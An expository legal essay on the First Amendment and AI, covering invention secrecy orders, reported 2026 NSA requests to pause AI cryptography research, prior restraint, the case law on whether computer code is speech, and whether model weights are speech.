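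The Federation of American Scientists reported that 5,680 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2016, including 121 new ones. Most secrecy orders apply to inventions that the government sponsored, but 49 of the new orders went to private inventors without government support.

Orders like these look much like prior restraints, but the few constitutional challenges so far have not changed the Act. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic applied for a patent in 2007 and received a secrecy order in 2009, at the Air Force's request, and another in 2013. They sued, arguing among other things that the Act violated the First Amendment because it stopped them from describing their invention to customers. By the time a judge considered the argument in 2015, the government had lifted the orders, so she held that the couple no longer had standing to make it. The government can avoid a ruling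 by lifting an order whenever it is willing to give up the secret. It later paid the couple $63,000 to settle the rest of the case.

The Act also has a gap that matters for AI research, because the Patent Office can impose secrecy only on people who apply for a patent, and under *Benson* nobody can patent mathematics. If Juniper found a faster way to factor large numbers, its makers could post the proof online without dealing with the Patent Office.

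### The cryptography findings of 2026

Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate privately over the internet. It relies on calculations like RSA's being hard to undo, but nobody has proved that they are. In September 2026, AI Frontiers warned that AI systems might find ways to undo them, and that intelligence agencies might then keep the discovery secret.

The government and the AI companies had begun talks by then. VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

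On 2 December the NSA urged organisations that run national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The next day the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some cryptography research at the NSA's behest.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, didn't affect the main US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

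Further details came out on 6 December. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause the work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. A Reuters story, which ran as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. The sources also described rules that the NSA was considering:

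- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

Reuters couldn't establish whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

By 8 December the basic facts were in dispute. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) said the NSA had "directed" the companies to limit their research, whereas Reuters reported only a request. The same day, Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), for Scripps News, reported that the agency disputed the claim that it had asked for a pause.

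### A request, a proposal and an order

The disagreement over the word matters in law because the First Amendment restricts only the government. A company that decides on its own to withhold a discovery therefore raises no constitutional question.

A government request is usually lawful too, but officials can't use one to disguise a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" titles and asked for their cooperation, and police officers then visited the distributors. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court treated the system as censorship because distributors reasonably felt they had to obey.

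Nobody has made public the facts that would show whether the AI companies were in a similar position. VandeHei compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and said that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. A company that needs an agency's goodwill to release its products may find a polite request hard to refuse, but none of the three has publicly complained of coercion. Sam Altman said on The a16z Show, a podcast that belongs to Andreessen's firm, that the government was right to make such decisions because encryption is "a little bit of special case".

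A proposal is not binding, so a court would probably refuse to hear a challenge until the NSA or another agency turned it into a rule. As of 8 December, no public report had described a binding order, and Democracy Now! noted that the NSA's legal authority to impose restrictions was unclear.

None of the existing secrecy laws fits private AI research well. The classification order applies to the government's own information, the Atomic Energy Act to nuclear information and the Invention Secrecy Act to patent applications. Export controls can stop a company from sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreign employees, but they generally exempt research that the company intends to publish. Mark and Scher expect that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could classify private AI research.

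Security clearances could let the government avoid some of these limits. Anyone who receives classified information must first sign a nondisclosure agreement, and courts enforce such agreements much more readily than they approve censorship. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had promised to submit his writing to the agency for review but published a book without doing so. The Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government didn't claim that the book contained secrets. A mathematician who accepted a clearance in order to keep working on codes might therefore give up much of the protection that Morland could claim.

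A clearance requirement would also exclude foreign citizens, who generally can't get a clearance. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to look at it.

### Could the government ban publication?

Mark and Scher question the legality of classifying AI research, even though they think it is sound policy. They argue that a scheme preventing private researchers from publishing would be a classic prior restraint. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, and the government cannot justify one just by citing national security. It would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It might get slightly more latitude with commercial research than with university research, because courts protect some commercial speech less strongly.

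Mark and Scher also point out that classifying information doesn't by itself stop anyone from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the newspapers obtained them, and the government still had to ask a court to stop publication. A judge would therefore ask about the harm from a particular paper rather than the dangers of AI in general. In 1979 the government could point to the results of hydrogen bomb tests. In 2025, Mark and Scher thought there had been no comparable demonstration for AI, and they found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even human extinction.

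The government would have a stronger case for restricting publication of a working attack on encryption than for restricting most AI research. Suppose the engineer in Ohio wants to publish a method, found by Juniper, that breaks a common form of encryption within a day on rented computers. Criminals could follow the published steps, so the harm would be fairly direct. It would also be irreparable, because nobody can recall a method once it is published. Spies who have been storing encrypted messages for years could start reading them.

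Immediacy would be harder to prove for the actual findings, since Anthropic and OpenAI said these posed no immediate threat. A government lawyer might reply that this is true only because the companies are withholding their methods. The answer would depend on how much work it takes to turn the mathematics into a usable attack. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break most public-key encryption. No such computer existed, so cryptographers had decades to design replacements. If the new weaknesses led to attacks that ran on ordinary computers, people would have much less time.

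The requested pause raises a different problem because it would stop researchers from making discoveries. The government could argue that running a model is conduct and rely on the *O'Brien* test, although a rule that let Juniper work on prime numbers but not on codes would single out a subject because of what people might learn. The Supreme Court has never decided how far the First Amendment protects research as distinct from publication.

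### Does rediscovery make secrecy futile?

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Andreessen made a similar argument about open-source AI, but it is stronger here. A country that learns how a hydrogen bomb works still needs plutonium and factories, whereas an attack on encryption needs only computers. The joint statement is evidence that rediscovery can happen easily, because two rival companies found weaknesses separately within a few months.

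The history of cryptography gives some idea of how long such secrets last. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, devised essentially the same method as RSA in 1973, and GCHQ kept it secret. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found it independently four years later. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept quiet about it after discussions with the NSA. Academics didn't publish the technique until around 1990, about fifteen years later. There may be older secrets that nobody outside the agencies has rediscovered.

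Other scientists may also fail to rediscover a withheld result. Early in the Second World War, physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. As Mark and Scher recount, German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. If the Americans had published, the Germans might have corrected their mistake.

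Secrecy can therefore gain time, and the dispute is about how much time and how useful it is. AI probably shortens that time. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. AI Frontiers cites an estimate from the US standards agency that new encryption methods take 10 to 20 years to come into general use. A 90-day delay would do little for organisations that need years to change their systems, but it would help Anthropic and OpenAI more, because they plan to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027.

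The case for secrecy is stronger when the worry is theft, because a thief doesn't need to rediscover anything and a company that has stopped the research has less for anyone to steal. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work and use it to crack encryption.

But a pause also hurts the people who defend computer systems. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that encryption becomes trustworthy when many researchers try to break it and report what they find. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys government agencies would hold, and an outside researcher, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in it. Castro also recalls that the NSA secretly influenced an official standard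 for generating encryption keys, which the standards agency later withdrew. This history is a particular problem for the first-look proposal because the NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, might sometimes prefer to exploit a weakness before anyone fixes it.

Withholding a method while warning people about the weakness, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, avoids some of these problems. Defenders can start replacing the vulnerable encryption, while attackers still have to work out the details. But other researchers learn from the warning that there is something to find, which may encourage them to look.

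All of this would count in court, because judges ask whether a prior restraint would work. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), a judge had restricted what newspapers could report before a murder trial, to protect the jury from prejudice. The Supreme Court struck the order down, partly because the crime had happened in a town of 850 people, where rumours would spread whatever the newspapers printed. It also faulted the judge for not considering other ways to protect the trial. For encryption, the obvious alternative is to replace the weak methods faster, which wouldn't restrict anyone's speech.

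It would also be harder to prove that a particular publication caused the harm if others were likely to make the same discovery. If a foreign laboratory would have found the same attack three months later, the engineer's paper would cause at most three months of damage. That could still be enough to justify an order against publication. Judge Warren thought it was enough that Morland's article might speed up another country's work on the bomb, and three months of open access to bank transfers could be disastrous. An order that expired once the main systems had changed their encryption would be much easier to defend than a permanent one. Even then, the government would probably have to drop the case if someone else published first, as it did after the Press Connection printed its letter.

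## When is computer code speech?

If the engineer in Ohio publishes an attack on encryption as a paper, she is plainly speaking. Suppose she instead publishes a program that carries out the attack for anyone who runs it. American courts did not settle the status of such programs in the 1990s, though many programmers believe they did so by deciding that "code is speech". The only federal appeals court to decide that in the 1990s withdrew its opinion a few months later, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

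Appeals courts agree that the First Amendment covers some code. They disagree about whether it covers all code that people could use to share ideas, or only code that someone is actually using that way. The main cases concern encryption, currency trading, DVDs and guns.

### The encryption cases

For much of the 1990s, Americans needed a licence to export encryption software, and the government counted posting it on the internet as exporting it. Printed code was exempt. Daniel Bernstein, who had designed an encryption method as a graduate student in California, wanted to put the source code online for other mathematicians to examine. He argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech.

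In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state their hypotheses precisely and let colleagues check their work, according to Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, where Judge Cheryl Ann Krause of the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, re-examined the older cases. The *Bernstein* majority gave no opinion on object code, because nobody had shown that people used it to express anything. Judge Bright, whose vote decided the case, added that source code also controls computers and "in that regard does not command protection". The dissenting judge called encryption source code a building tool.

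The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing, and the court dropped the rehearing as moot. *Bernstein* binds no court, though lawyers still quote it and Krause found it illuminating.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The government told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such code but needed a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share what they know and think about their field. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate.

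The judges called code "protected", but they decided only that the First Amendment covers it. They sent the case back to a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, without saying whether the export rules would pass. By then the government had largely stopped requiring licences for source code that anyone could download, so the programmers got most of what they wanted without a final ruling. That may be why many people remember the encryption cases as a victory in court.

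*Junger* is still the law in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. If Ohio barred Juniper's makers from posting their training program online, a federal judge there would have to treat the source code as speech and ask the state to justify the rule.

### Trading signals and DVDs

*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned a program called Recurrence, which told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers advised customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. A federal regulator said the sellers were giving trading advice and had to register. The sellers answered that the program was speech. The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York, Connecticut and Vermont, sided with the regulator, reasoning that the sellers had designed the program to make customers act without any "intercession of the mind or the will" (quoted in Blackman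 and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The court distinguished this from distributing software to convey information or opinions. The sellers would have had a better argument if they had offered Recurrence to economists who wanted to study its method.

The Second Circuit built on that decision in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Film studios had encrypted their DVDs so that only approved players could show them. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS that removed the encryption. The studios sued under a federal law against trafficking in such tools.

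The court considered three audiences that a programmer might address through code:

- **A computer.** The First Amendment never covers a programmer's instructions to a machine, even though they are communication in a loose sense.
- **A user who runs the program.** Coverage depends on whether the program conveys something to the user's mind. A brief human action that merely sets the program going, such as a mouse click, doesn't turn its function into speech.
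- **Another programmer.** The court presumed coverage when code reaches someone who can read it. This applied to object code as well as source code, because people can extract information from both.

A file on a public website can reach all three audiences. Some visitors to Corley's site presumably studied DeCSS, while others just wanted to copy a film. The judges dealt with this by accepting that the code was speech and then asking what the law targeted. They decided that the law applied to DeCSS only because the program could make a computer decrypt a DVD, and that this capability was not speech. The law was therefore content-neutral and passed intermediate scrutiny.

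Critics of the film studios printed the DVD-decryption program DeCSS on T-shirts and rewrote it as a long series of haiku. These versions conveyed the same method, but someone had to type the program from the T-shirt into a computer before it could decrypt a DVD.

The programmers lost both *Vartuli* and *Corley*, which remain good law. Of the four, only Bernstein won outright, and the court withdrew its opinion in his case.

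### Printable guns in New Jersey

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, publishes files for making guns with 3D printers. Its best-known design, the Liberator, is a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The company and the federal government settled an earlier dispute before any court resolved the First Amendment question, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article in a University of Richmond law journal.

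In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing the files for people in the state. It took them off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on USB drives. That November the legislature made it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, or to distribute certain digital files to anyone in New Jersey who lacked such a licence. The distribution ban covers design files and other digital models that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a part of one. Distribution includes giving the files away or displaying them online. In 2022 the legislature raised the offence from the third degree to the second, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. A second-degree crime in New Jersey normally carries a prison sentence of five to ten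 years.

Defense Distributed resumed publishing online in 2020, but it screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey. It and the Second Amendment Foundation, whose members want the files, argued in court that the ban violated the First Amendment. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the case in 2023 because the plaintiffs hadn't given him enough facts to tell whether the files were expressive. He told them what was missing and let them add it, but they chose to appeal on the complaint they had. They had argued that all computer code is protected expression, and perhaps they wanted a higher court to rule on that claim without examining particular files.

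The Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause wrote that the complaint had two gaps. First, the plaintiffs hadn't said which of their files the statute applied to. Their collection included text files about federal gun laws, which New Jersey doesn't restrict. It also included "files concerning" the Liberator, and she couldn't tell whether these were printable designs or accounts of the pistol's history. Second, even if the statute restricted some of the files, the plaintiffs had said too little about what those files communicated. They claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which Krause treated as a conclusion without supporting facts.

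The Third Circuit decided only that the complaint failed to show that the First Amendment covered the files. It did not decide that the files were unprotected, or even that the First Amendment didn't cover them, and it did not reach later questions such as whether the ban is content-based or a prior restraint. Groups on both sides of the gun debate overstated the decision in their headlines. AmmoLand published *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026), and Everytown Law published *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. Everytown, a gun-control group, had supported New Jersey in the case.

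The Second Amendment Foundation, which lost the case, described the ruling more accurately. Its *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributed the dismissal largely to technicalities and perceived gaps in the facts. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even presented the decision as good news for technology companies, because it confirmed that the First Amendment can cover code.

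Still, Defense Distributed can't file a better complaint, because the judge dismissed the case "with prejudice", which bars the same plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again. Another publisher could bring them. The Third Circuit also rejected an argument that the statute was too vague to obey, and held that the plaintiffs had no standing to make a Second Amendment claim, since none of them said the law had stopped them from printing a gun.

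The plaintiffs have some reason to feel unfairly treated. At this stage of a lawsuit, judges must accept the facts in a complaint as true, and the plaintiffs gave some about how the files work. They distinguished design files, which people use to build and alter digital models, from manufacturing files, which are ready for a printer. They said that neither kind runs by itself, and that making a gun also takes other software and human judgment. This makes the files sound more like blueprints than like Recurrence. But the plaintiffs didn't say which of their files were design files and which were manufacturing files, or what a person might learn from opening one. One paragraph might have been enough, if it explained that the Liberator file is a design file and that hobbyists study it to see how a plastic barrel survives a shot.

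### Code and musical scores

Krause disagreed with *Junger* mainly over its comparison of code to a musical score. She accepted that both take training to read and that specialists use both to communicate. But she argued that a score has no purely functional use, because playing music is always expressive. Code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing, such as adjust a fuel pump, so a judge can't assume that a given piece of code is speech.

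She borrowed her other comparisons from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised the early code cases in 2000. Robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob a bank, and a kick in the shins communicates very well what a kick in the shins is, but neither is speech. So an act isn't speech just because it could teach somebody something.

This argument defeats the claim that all code is speech, though it applies better to running code than to publishing it. Unlike a kick, which hurts as soon as it lands, a program does nothing until somebody runs it, and that is usually someone other than its author. A person who posts the source code of a virus is therefore more like someone who publishes a description of a robbery than like the robber. Krause was not quite right to write that code, unlike a score, can make things happen "by the very fact of its having been written".

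A player piano is a difficult case for both courts. Its punched paper roll is much like object code, a set of instructions that a machine follows and hardly anyone can read. Yet a law against rolls that play protest songs would obviously restrict expression. Similarly, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the First Amendment protects video games, although people buy them as software to run. In these examples, the machine's expressive output matters, whether or not anyone can read the instructions.

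The plaintiffs also argued that their files are information and that the Supreme Court treats sharing information as speech. They cited a 2011 case in which the justices struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of doctors' prescription records and remarked that creating and spreading information is speech. Krause answered that the remark wasn't part of the decision, since the justices had been willing to assume that the records were a mere commodity. The justices objected to the law because the state wanted to suppress drug companies' marketing.

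She thought design files were closer to aeronautical charts. A court had once contrasted such charts with a book about wild mushrooms. It called the book "pure thought and expression" but compared a chart to a compass, because a pilot relies on the chart as a tool. The comparison is helpful, but the court's comments about charts were an aside in a lawsuit by readers of the mushroom book who had fallen ill, and the court was deciding whether a publisher must pay for errors. Judges would probably take a free-speech objection more seriously if a state banned one airport's charts to keep people from knowing where the runways were.

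### The Third Circuit's factors

Krause held that whoever claims the protection of the First Amendment must show that the particular use of code that a law burdens involves communicating ideas. She listed what a court should consider:

1. the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code
2. how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it
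3. who is communicating through the code, and to whom
4. what the code is for, which may be performing a function, expressing an idea or both
5. what the code communicates, if anything

She gave no weights to these factors and did not apply them in detail, because the complaint had too few facts.

Whether Juniper's training program counted as speech would depend on what the company did with it. If the engineer posted the source code alongside a paper so that other researchers could check her method, the factors would strongly favour coverage, much as the evidence about peer review favoured Bernstein. If the company's servers downloaded a compiled version and ran it, no person would learn anything and the First Amendment would not apply. If she instead emailed the source code to a customer who couldn't read it and only wanted to run it, a court might well find that this was not speech, because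 the purpose and audience would be different even though the text was the same.

So in the Third Circuit, whether a file is speech depends on how people use it. This fits actual software use better than a rule about file types would, and it gives lawyers a way to argue about newer kinds of file, including model weights. It also makes the outcome harder to predict. Some visitors to a public website study the code and others only run it, and Krause did not explain how many must study it for the code to count as speech. The Second Circuit took a simpler approach in *Corley*, treating code on a public site as speech and then considering its function.

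Two weeks after the Third Circuit's decision, a federal judge in Florida called its approach persuasive and denied temporary relief to a company called CTRLPew because the company's pleadings lacked the facts needed to apply the factors. Blackman and Flores cite this as a sign that the approach is spreading.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

After the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026, Josh Blackman and Charles Flores, who represent Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, asked the Supreme Court to take it (No. 26-184). The first of the petition's two questions concerns the case's transfer from Texas to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, held that the Texas judge was wrong to transfer the case and had him ask for it back, but the New Jersey court refused. If the justices took only that question and ruled for the petitioners,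 the case would probably return to Texas, and the Third Circuit's ruling on code might lose its force without the justices addressing code at all.

The second question is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with additional signs of expressiveness. Blackman and Flores say the appeals courts are split. In their account, the Sixth Circuit treats code that communicates as speech and considers its function later, when deciding whether the government may restrict it. The Third Circuit considers function first and can end the case on that basis. They add that *Corley* supports *Junger*, and that the appeals court in Washington, DC, said in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022) that all the circuits to address the issue agreed.

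The order of the steps matters in practice. If the First Amendment covers the files, New Jersey must present evidence that its ban passes at least intermediate scrutiny, whereas otherwise it needs only a rational reason. A plaintiff in the Third Circuit must also explain the technology in the complaint, before the usual evidence-gathering begins, and Blackman and Flores warn that this could require an expert if the technology is unfamiliar.

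Some writers compare code to threats and to incitement, which is speech intended and likely to cause imminent crime. Governments can punish both, but courts treat them as speech and ask when punishment is allowed. These writers argue that code that contributes to some practical result should get the same treatment. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a threat frightens people only if they understand it, while much harmful code does its damage without anyone reading it. Under *O'Brien*, a state may regulate that kind of harm most freely.

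Blackman and Flores also point out that the Supreme Court has extended the First Amendment to new media, from films in 1952 to the internet in 1997. But people watch films and read websites. Neither medium has ever had a large class of products like washing machine software, which nobody reads and which conveys nothing to the person using the machine.

New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The justices asked for a response on 24 September, which suggests that at least one of them was interested, and the state filed a brief opposing review on 25 November. That brief is the last entry on the Supreme Court's docket page, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), which shows no new date for the justices to consider the petition. The Court accepts only a small share of petitions.

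New Jersey could draw several answers to the claimed split from Krause's opinion. *Junger* was about source code a professor wrote to teach people, and the Third Circuit might well have found that code expressive too. Krause said she was joining the other circuits in holding that the First Amendment can cover code. She also doubted that design files fit the distinction between source code and object code, so a judge in the Sixth Circuit might not think *Junger* decides this case. *Green* is weak support for the split because the government conceded coverage there, as Blackman and Flores acknowledge.

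The circuit split is nonetheless real. The Third Circuit expressly rejected *Junger*'s reasoning, and a programmer who posts source code in New Jersey has to prove something that a programmer in Ohio does not. The complaint is a more serious obstacle to Supreme Court review. No court has established what the files contain, and the petitioners declined an invitation to explain, though they call the case an "unusually clean" one for deciding the question because no facts are in dispute. Justices who wanted to settle the status of code might prefer to wait for a case with a fuller record.

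### Viruses and ransomware

Krause tested the idea that all code is speech by considering computer viruses and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. She wrote that a law against distributing such programs isn't unconstitutional just because programmers write them, and that the First Amendment does not give absolute protection to a manufacturer whose product causes damage because of defective code.

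Blackman and Flores do not discuss Krause's examples, but they could accept both. Suppose a gang emails ransomware to a hospital. If the First Amendment covered the program, a court following *Corley* would apply intermediate scrutiny. The gang would still lose, because the state has a strong interest in keeping hospitals running that is unrelated to suppressing ideas. The examples therefore refute the claim that code is immune from regulation, but not the claim that the First Amendment covers it.

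Ransomware causes more trouble for the words "communicative" and "without more". The gang sends object code. A clerk at the hospital who opens the attachment learns nothing from it, at least until a ransom demand appears on the screen, but an expert could take the program apart and learn how it works. If that possibility makes the program communicative, the word excludes almost no software. If it doesn't, a judge has to explain why, and would probably say that the gang was not trying to tell the clerk anything about programming. That is a judgment about purpose and audience, which are two of the Third Circuit's factors. So the petitioners must either accept that the First Amendment covers the gang's email or allow courts to require something more.

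The petitioners might accept this, on the ground that coverage does little harm if the government wins whenever the danger is real. That argument depends on courts continuing to apply intermediate scrutiny. A ban on ransomware singles out programs by the instructions they contain, so a defendant could argue that it is content-based and must pass strict scrutiny. *Corley* avoided that result by holding that a program's effect on a computer is not speech. The petitioners would therefore need a court to separate function from expression at the second step, although they objected when the Third Circuit did so at the first.

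Their best argument is that wrongly denying First Amendment coverage is usually worse than wrongly granting it. A security researcher who publishes the source code of some ransomware, with notes to help hospitals recognise it, ought to be covered, and under the Third Circuit's factors she very likely would be. But if a judge misunderstood the technology and decided otherwise, the state could punish her with hardly any justification. Wrongly granting coverage is usually less serious because a government defending a ban on real ransomware can easily produce evidence of the harm.

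On the other hand, software now controls cars, medical devices and kitchen appliances. If every program were speech, a carmaker could demand that a regulator justify, under the First Amendment, a recall over faulty braking software. The regulator would normally win, but judges would be reviewing many ordinary safety rules that they now leave to legislatures and agencies.

*Corley*'s three audiences offer a reasonable compromise. A court could presume coverage when someone publishes code in a form that others can read and learn from, and require evidence of coverage when the code goes only to machines or to people who will just run it. The security researcher would then be presumed covered, but the gang and the car manufacturer would need to provide evidence.

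Files for printable guns would be harder to classify. A design file that hobbyists open, study and alter would probably count as speech, while a file that is ready to print is closer to an instruction to a machine. New Jersey would have to justify its ban on the design files. It might well succeed, since untraceable guns are a serious concern and the statute leaves people free to write about how such guns work. But it would have to explain why it isn't enough to punish people who print guns, which the same statute already does.

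## Are the weights of an AI model speech?

No American court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. In late October 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still called the answer unclear. Cases about computer code suggest that the First Amendment usually doesn't cover weights, with a few exceptions that could matter a good deal.

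The question is practical because some developers publish their weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such open-weight models, explains that other people can then reuse, modify and adapt them for new purposes. A developer who has published the weights cannot cut off a user, as it could if it kept them private and offered the model through a website. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) criticised moves in the United States to stop people using Chinese models, many of which have open weights.

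### What people can read in the weights

The engineer in Ohio and her colleagues wrote Juniper's source code, but nobody chose its weights. The training program set the weights to random numbers at first. It then had the model predict the next word in some text, compared the prediction with the actual word, and adjusted the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeated this over an enormous quantity of text. The company decided what text to use and how to make the adjustments, but it could not have predicted the value of any particular weight.

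Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, prints the source code for a toy model next to a list of weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't say what the weights mean, and a real model has billions of them.

Researchers can use other software to learn something about the weights, in a field called interpretability. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote a rhyming couplet. The model had selected possible rhymes before it began the second line, and when the team suppressed the word it was going to use, it ended the line with a different one. The team said its method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Later that year, researchers at OpenAI trained small models in which almost all the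 weights were zero. They could then trace each connection a model used to choose the right closing quotation mark in a line of Python, though such models take a lot of compute to train for what they can do.

In January 2026 other researchers, at Stanford, reported that they had prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce nearly the whole of the first Harry Potter book, which the model had memorised.

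These researchers ran the models or analysed them with other programs, rather than opening a file and reading it. Most of what a large model has learned is still obscure. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that the people who study the insides of AI models largely do not understand how the models work.

### The case against coverage

In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla, and many other organisations and academics warned the US government that courts might apply the First Amendment to export controls on weights. They cited the cases about source code. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote his article in reply.

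He argues that code is speech only when people use it much as they use other forms of communication. Cryptographers used source code to explain their ideas to one another, but people use weights to make a computer apply the model to an input, which is called inference. He accepts that someone can learn about a model by examining its weights, but replies, quoting Orin Kerr, that people can also learn about a padlock by taking it apart.

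A defender of coverage could say that weights are scientific data, like seismograph readings, which are also hard to understand in raw form. Rozenshtein grants that weights are in some sense a compressed version of the text used in training. But he says people rarely use them to describe anything, because their main use is as part of the instructions for inference.

Mark and Scher also think courts would probably not protect weights, although they expect courts to protect the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write, read and discuss. They compare a model to a skyscraper. Building plans communicate ideas between architects, engineers and masons, but that doesn't mean the First Amendment protects the fire exits. They admit the comparison is imperfect because a language model's function, unlike a fire exit's, is to produce language.

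In the conference presentation *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) similarly argue that distributing weights is conduct, because weights are "predominantly functional" and people do not use them as a medium of communication. They also note that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that could be stolen, but this doesn't help much with the legal question, since manuscripts are speech and can also be stolen.

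These writers argue that people can't read weights and that people don't use them to communicate. The first argument gets weaker as interpretability improves, and it would be odd if a file became speech because somebody invented a better tool for analysing it. The second doesn't depend on interpretability. Even if researchers could explain every number in Juniper, most people would still download the file to ask the model about chemistry.

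Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. If someone published weights mainly to protest AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win under the *O'Brien* test. The more important exception concerns users. A government can't ban a video game by saying that its object code is not speech, because the ban would keep people from playing the game. A restriction on weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to use the model. Rozenshtein answers that most users reach AI models through a company's website or app and never need the weights.

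That answer wouldn't settle whether a ban on Chinese models is constitutional. A Chinese company publishing from China has no First Amendment rights, but in 1965 the Supreme Court upheld the right of Americans to receive foreign political propaganda by post. If Congress banned a model because its answers favoured the Chinese government, an American user would have a strong case, and telling her to use an American company's website instead wouldn't address her objection. Her case would be much weaker if Congress banned the model because it wrote software with hidden security flaws.

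### The dispute over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have restricted the release of some weights. Under the version the state senate passed, a developer of one of the largest models could certify that it had reasonably excluded certain hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. A developer that couldn't certify this would have had to take precautions to stop users from exploiting those capabilities. Nobody can enforce such precautions on a stranger's computer, so the bill would have prevented developers from openly releasing models they could not certify.

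Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, defended the bill's constitutionality in the Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that critics had made two weak free speech arguments against it.

The first argument was that code is speech, so restricting the distribution of weights is censorship. They replied that weights are almost never any human being's expression, because nobody writes them or can read them. To decide whether conduct such as displaying a flag counts as speech, the Supreme Court has asked whether the person meant to convey a particular message and whether viewers were likely to understand it. Weights meet neither condition. The bill would also have restricted weights because of what they enable people to do, and courts have upheld restrictions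 of that kind even on source code.

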